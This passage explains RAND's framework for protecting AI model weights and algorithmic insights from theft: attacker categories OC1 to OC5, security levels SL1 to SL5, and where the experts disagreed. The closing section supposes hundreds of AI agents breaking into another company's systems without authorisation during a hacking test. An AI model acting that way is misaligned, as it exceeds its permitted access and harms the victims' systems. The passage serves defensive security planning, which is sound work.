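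The scores can also overstate the danger. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker move closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. A theft that needs three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, succeeds about 34% of the time. The scores assume an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences, so they do not describe a well-protected AI laboratory.

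Each of OC3's scores reflects whichever member of the category is best at that type of attack, so few real attackers would deserve all of them. The score for zero-days may reflect a criminal gang, while the score for gaining further access may reflect an insider. Lapsus$, for example, had about the right number of people for OC3 but not the technical experience.

The table also differs from the Defense Science Board's scale on who can tamper with products. That older scale had no tier for the gang that bribed a worker at a card reader factory. RAND gives an OC3 operation a 60–80% chance of compromising services or equipment that the target uses, so the gang fits in that tier. It gives even OC5 only a 20–40% chance of planting a backdoor in an access control system.

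Nine types of attack score 1 for every category up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, although RAND counts eight in its text. They include armed break-ins and having an agent apply for a job. These are the attacks a company can most easily overlook if it prepares only for criminals.

### What the security levels require

| Level | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
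| SL1 | Multifactor login, fairly frequent software updates | – |
| SL2 | Weights stored only on servers, mandatory external security reviews | – |
| SL3 | Fewer people with access, a programme against insider threats, interfaces that make copying difficult | Two |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, a security team of about 100 | Four |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network for the weights outside production use, supervision of everyone with access | Eight |

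Each level includes everything in the levels below it, as in the Australian maturity model. RAND generally recommends having mature controls at one level before investing in the next, although a company with only a few years to reach a high level may have to start early on the measures that take longest.

Model weights are large, so limiting outbound data slows their theft. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes may leave the isolated network each month. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 40 months to remove two terabytes of weights.

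The definition of the highest level is worded more cautiously than the others. SL1 to SL4 describe systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, while SL5 describes one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it.

AI developers had already begun to publish policies that set precautions according to a model's capabilities, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023. RAND found that such policies often named the attackers a model should be safe from but did not yet include concrete security plans, and it designed its levels to fill that gap. Google DeepMind adopted the levels in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which recommended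 security in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on which dangerous capabilities a model had reached. RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a developer that promises SL3 still has to explain how others can verify that it has met that level.

### Where the experts disagreed

RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about physical break-ins, supply chains and human spies. Two of the most disputed topics were side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a computer's electromagnetic emissions, and large-scale access to zero-days. Most agreed that nobody could be very sure about attacks specific to AI.

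The experts likewise mostly agreed on the defences in SL1 and SL2 and argued about details of SL3. Some thought that SL3 would be enough against every attacker, which would make SL4 and SL5 a great waste of money. Others thought that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation, in which case SL5 could not provide the protection its definition requires.

They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted the weights could not be secure unless the company cut that number to the low tens. Others considered this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that part of this disagreement would go away if researchers could work with a model through an interface that made copying its weights difficult.

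The scores hide much of this disagreement. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or verbal judgements instead of numbers. RAND combined their responses into what it calls a conceptual "center of mass", not a mathematical average. A score of 3 might therefore mean that all the experts gave an attack an even chance of success, or that half thought it easy and half thought it nearly impossible.

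More evidence might not settle the argument soon. Many of the national security experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. If so, outsiders who rely on public cases will underestimate OC5, but they cannot check the experts' claim.

### The 2026 extension to algorithmic insights

In July 2026, RAND extended the framework to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) keeps the definitions of OC1 to OC5 unchanged and pairs them with five "insight security levels". It draws on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts.

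Insights are harder to protect than weights because they have no minimum size. An employee can explain some valuable techniques in a few sentences, so a monthly limit of 50 gigabytes on outgoing data would not stop the leak. Insights are also spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation their central principle, restricting each insight to the people who need it.

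A stolen insight, such as a training method, is less immediately useful than stolen weights. The thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to apply it, but can then reuse it in new models. A small criminal gang might be able to run stolen weights but get little from a training method except by selling it.

The extension lists 44 types of attack. Most come from the 2024 report, and six are new, including elicitation (getting someone to reveal an insight in conversation), risks from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

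The experts rated several types of attack as feasible for every category of operation, even OC1. These include attacks that use exposed passwords, badly configured systems, social engineering, former employees or weaknesses in the software supply chain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this mainly to human and procedural failures by the defender, not to the attacker's technical skill. An operation's category is a poor guide to whether these attacks could succeed, much as the Pentagon's red teams always got in with Tier I and II methods.

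The rating for software supply chains changed greatly from 2024, when RAND gave an OC1 operation at most a 20% chance of compromising code that the target builds into its own software. The attack may have become easier, but the two ratings are not directly comparable. The later experts considered a different asset, and they answered yes or no for each type of attack before RAND converted the totals to a five-point scale.

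The extension also brings back some of the accidents that the 2024 categories left out. Its experts worried particularly about employees who reveal too much in conference talks or casual conversation without meaning harm. An AI coding assistant with broad access to a company's code can also reveal too much by showing one team's restricted work to another. The extension treats this as a type of attack, although there may be no attacker.

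### AI workers and AI intruders

AI that can do a hacker's work makes the categories harder to apply, because they are based on an operation's staff, time and budget. An OC3 operation only has to be "comparable to" ten professionals, so one person whose AI agents do the work of ten experienced hackers could qualify, perhaps on an OC1 budget. Attacks that AI agents start without authorisation are harder to classify. Suppose that 500 agents, during a test of their hacking skills, break into another company's computers although nobody told them to. If each agent counts as a person, the headcount falls between OC4 and OC5, but no human team planned the attack or gave it a budget. Agents like these may also work inside the company whose weights need protection, with access that its staff gave them. RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the research team, and it is unclear from the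 definition of OC3 whether an AI agent with the same access would count as one.
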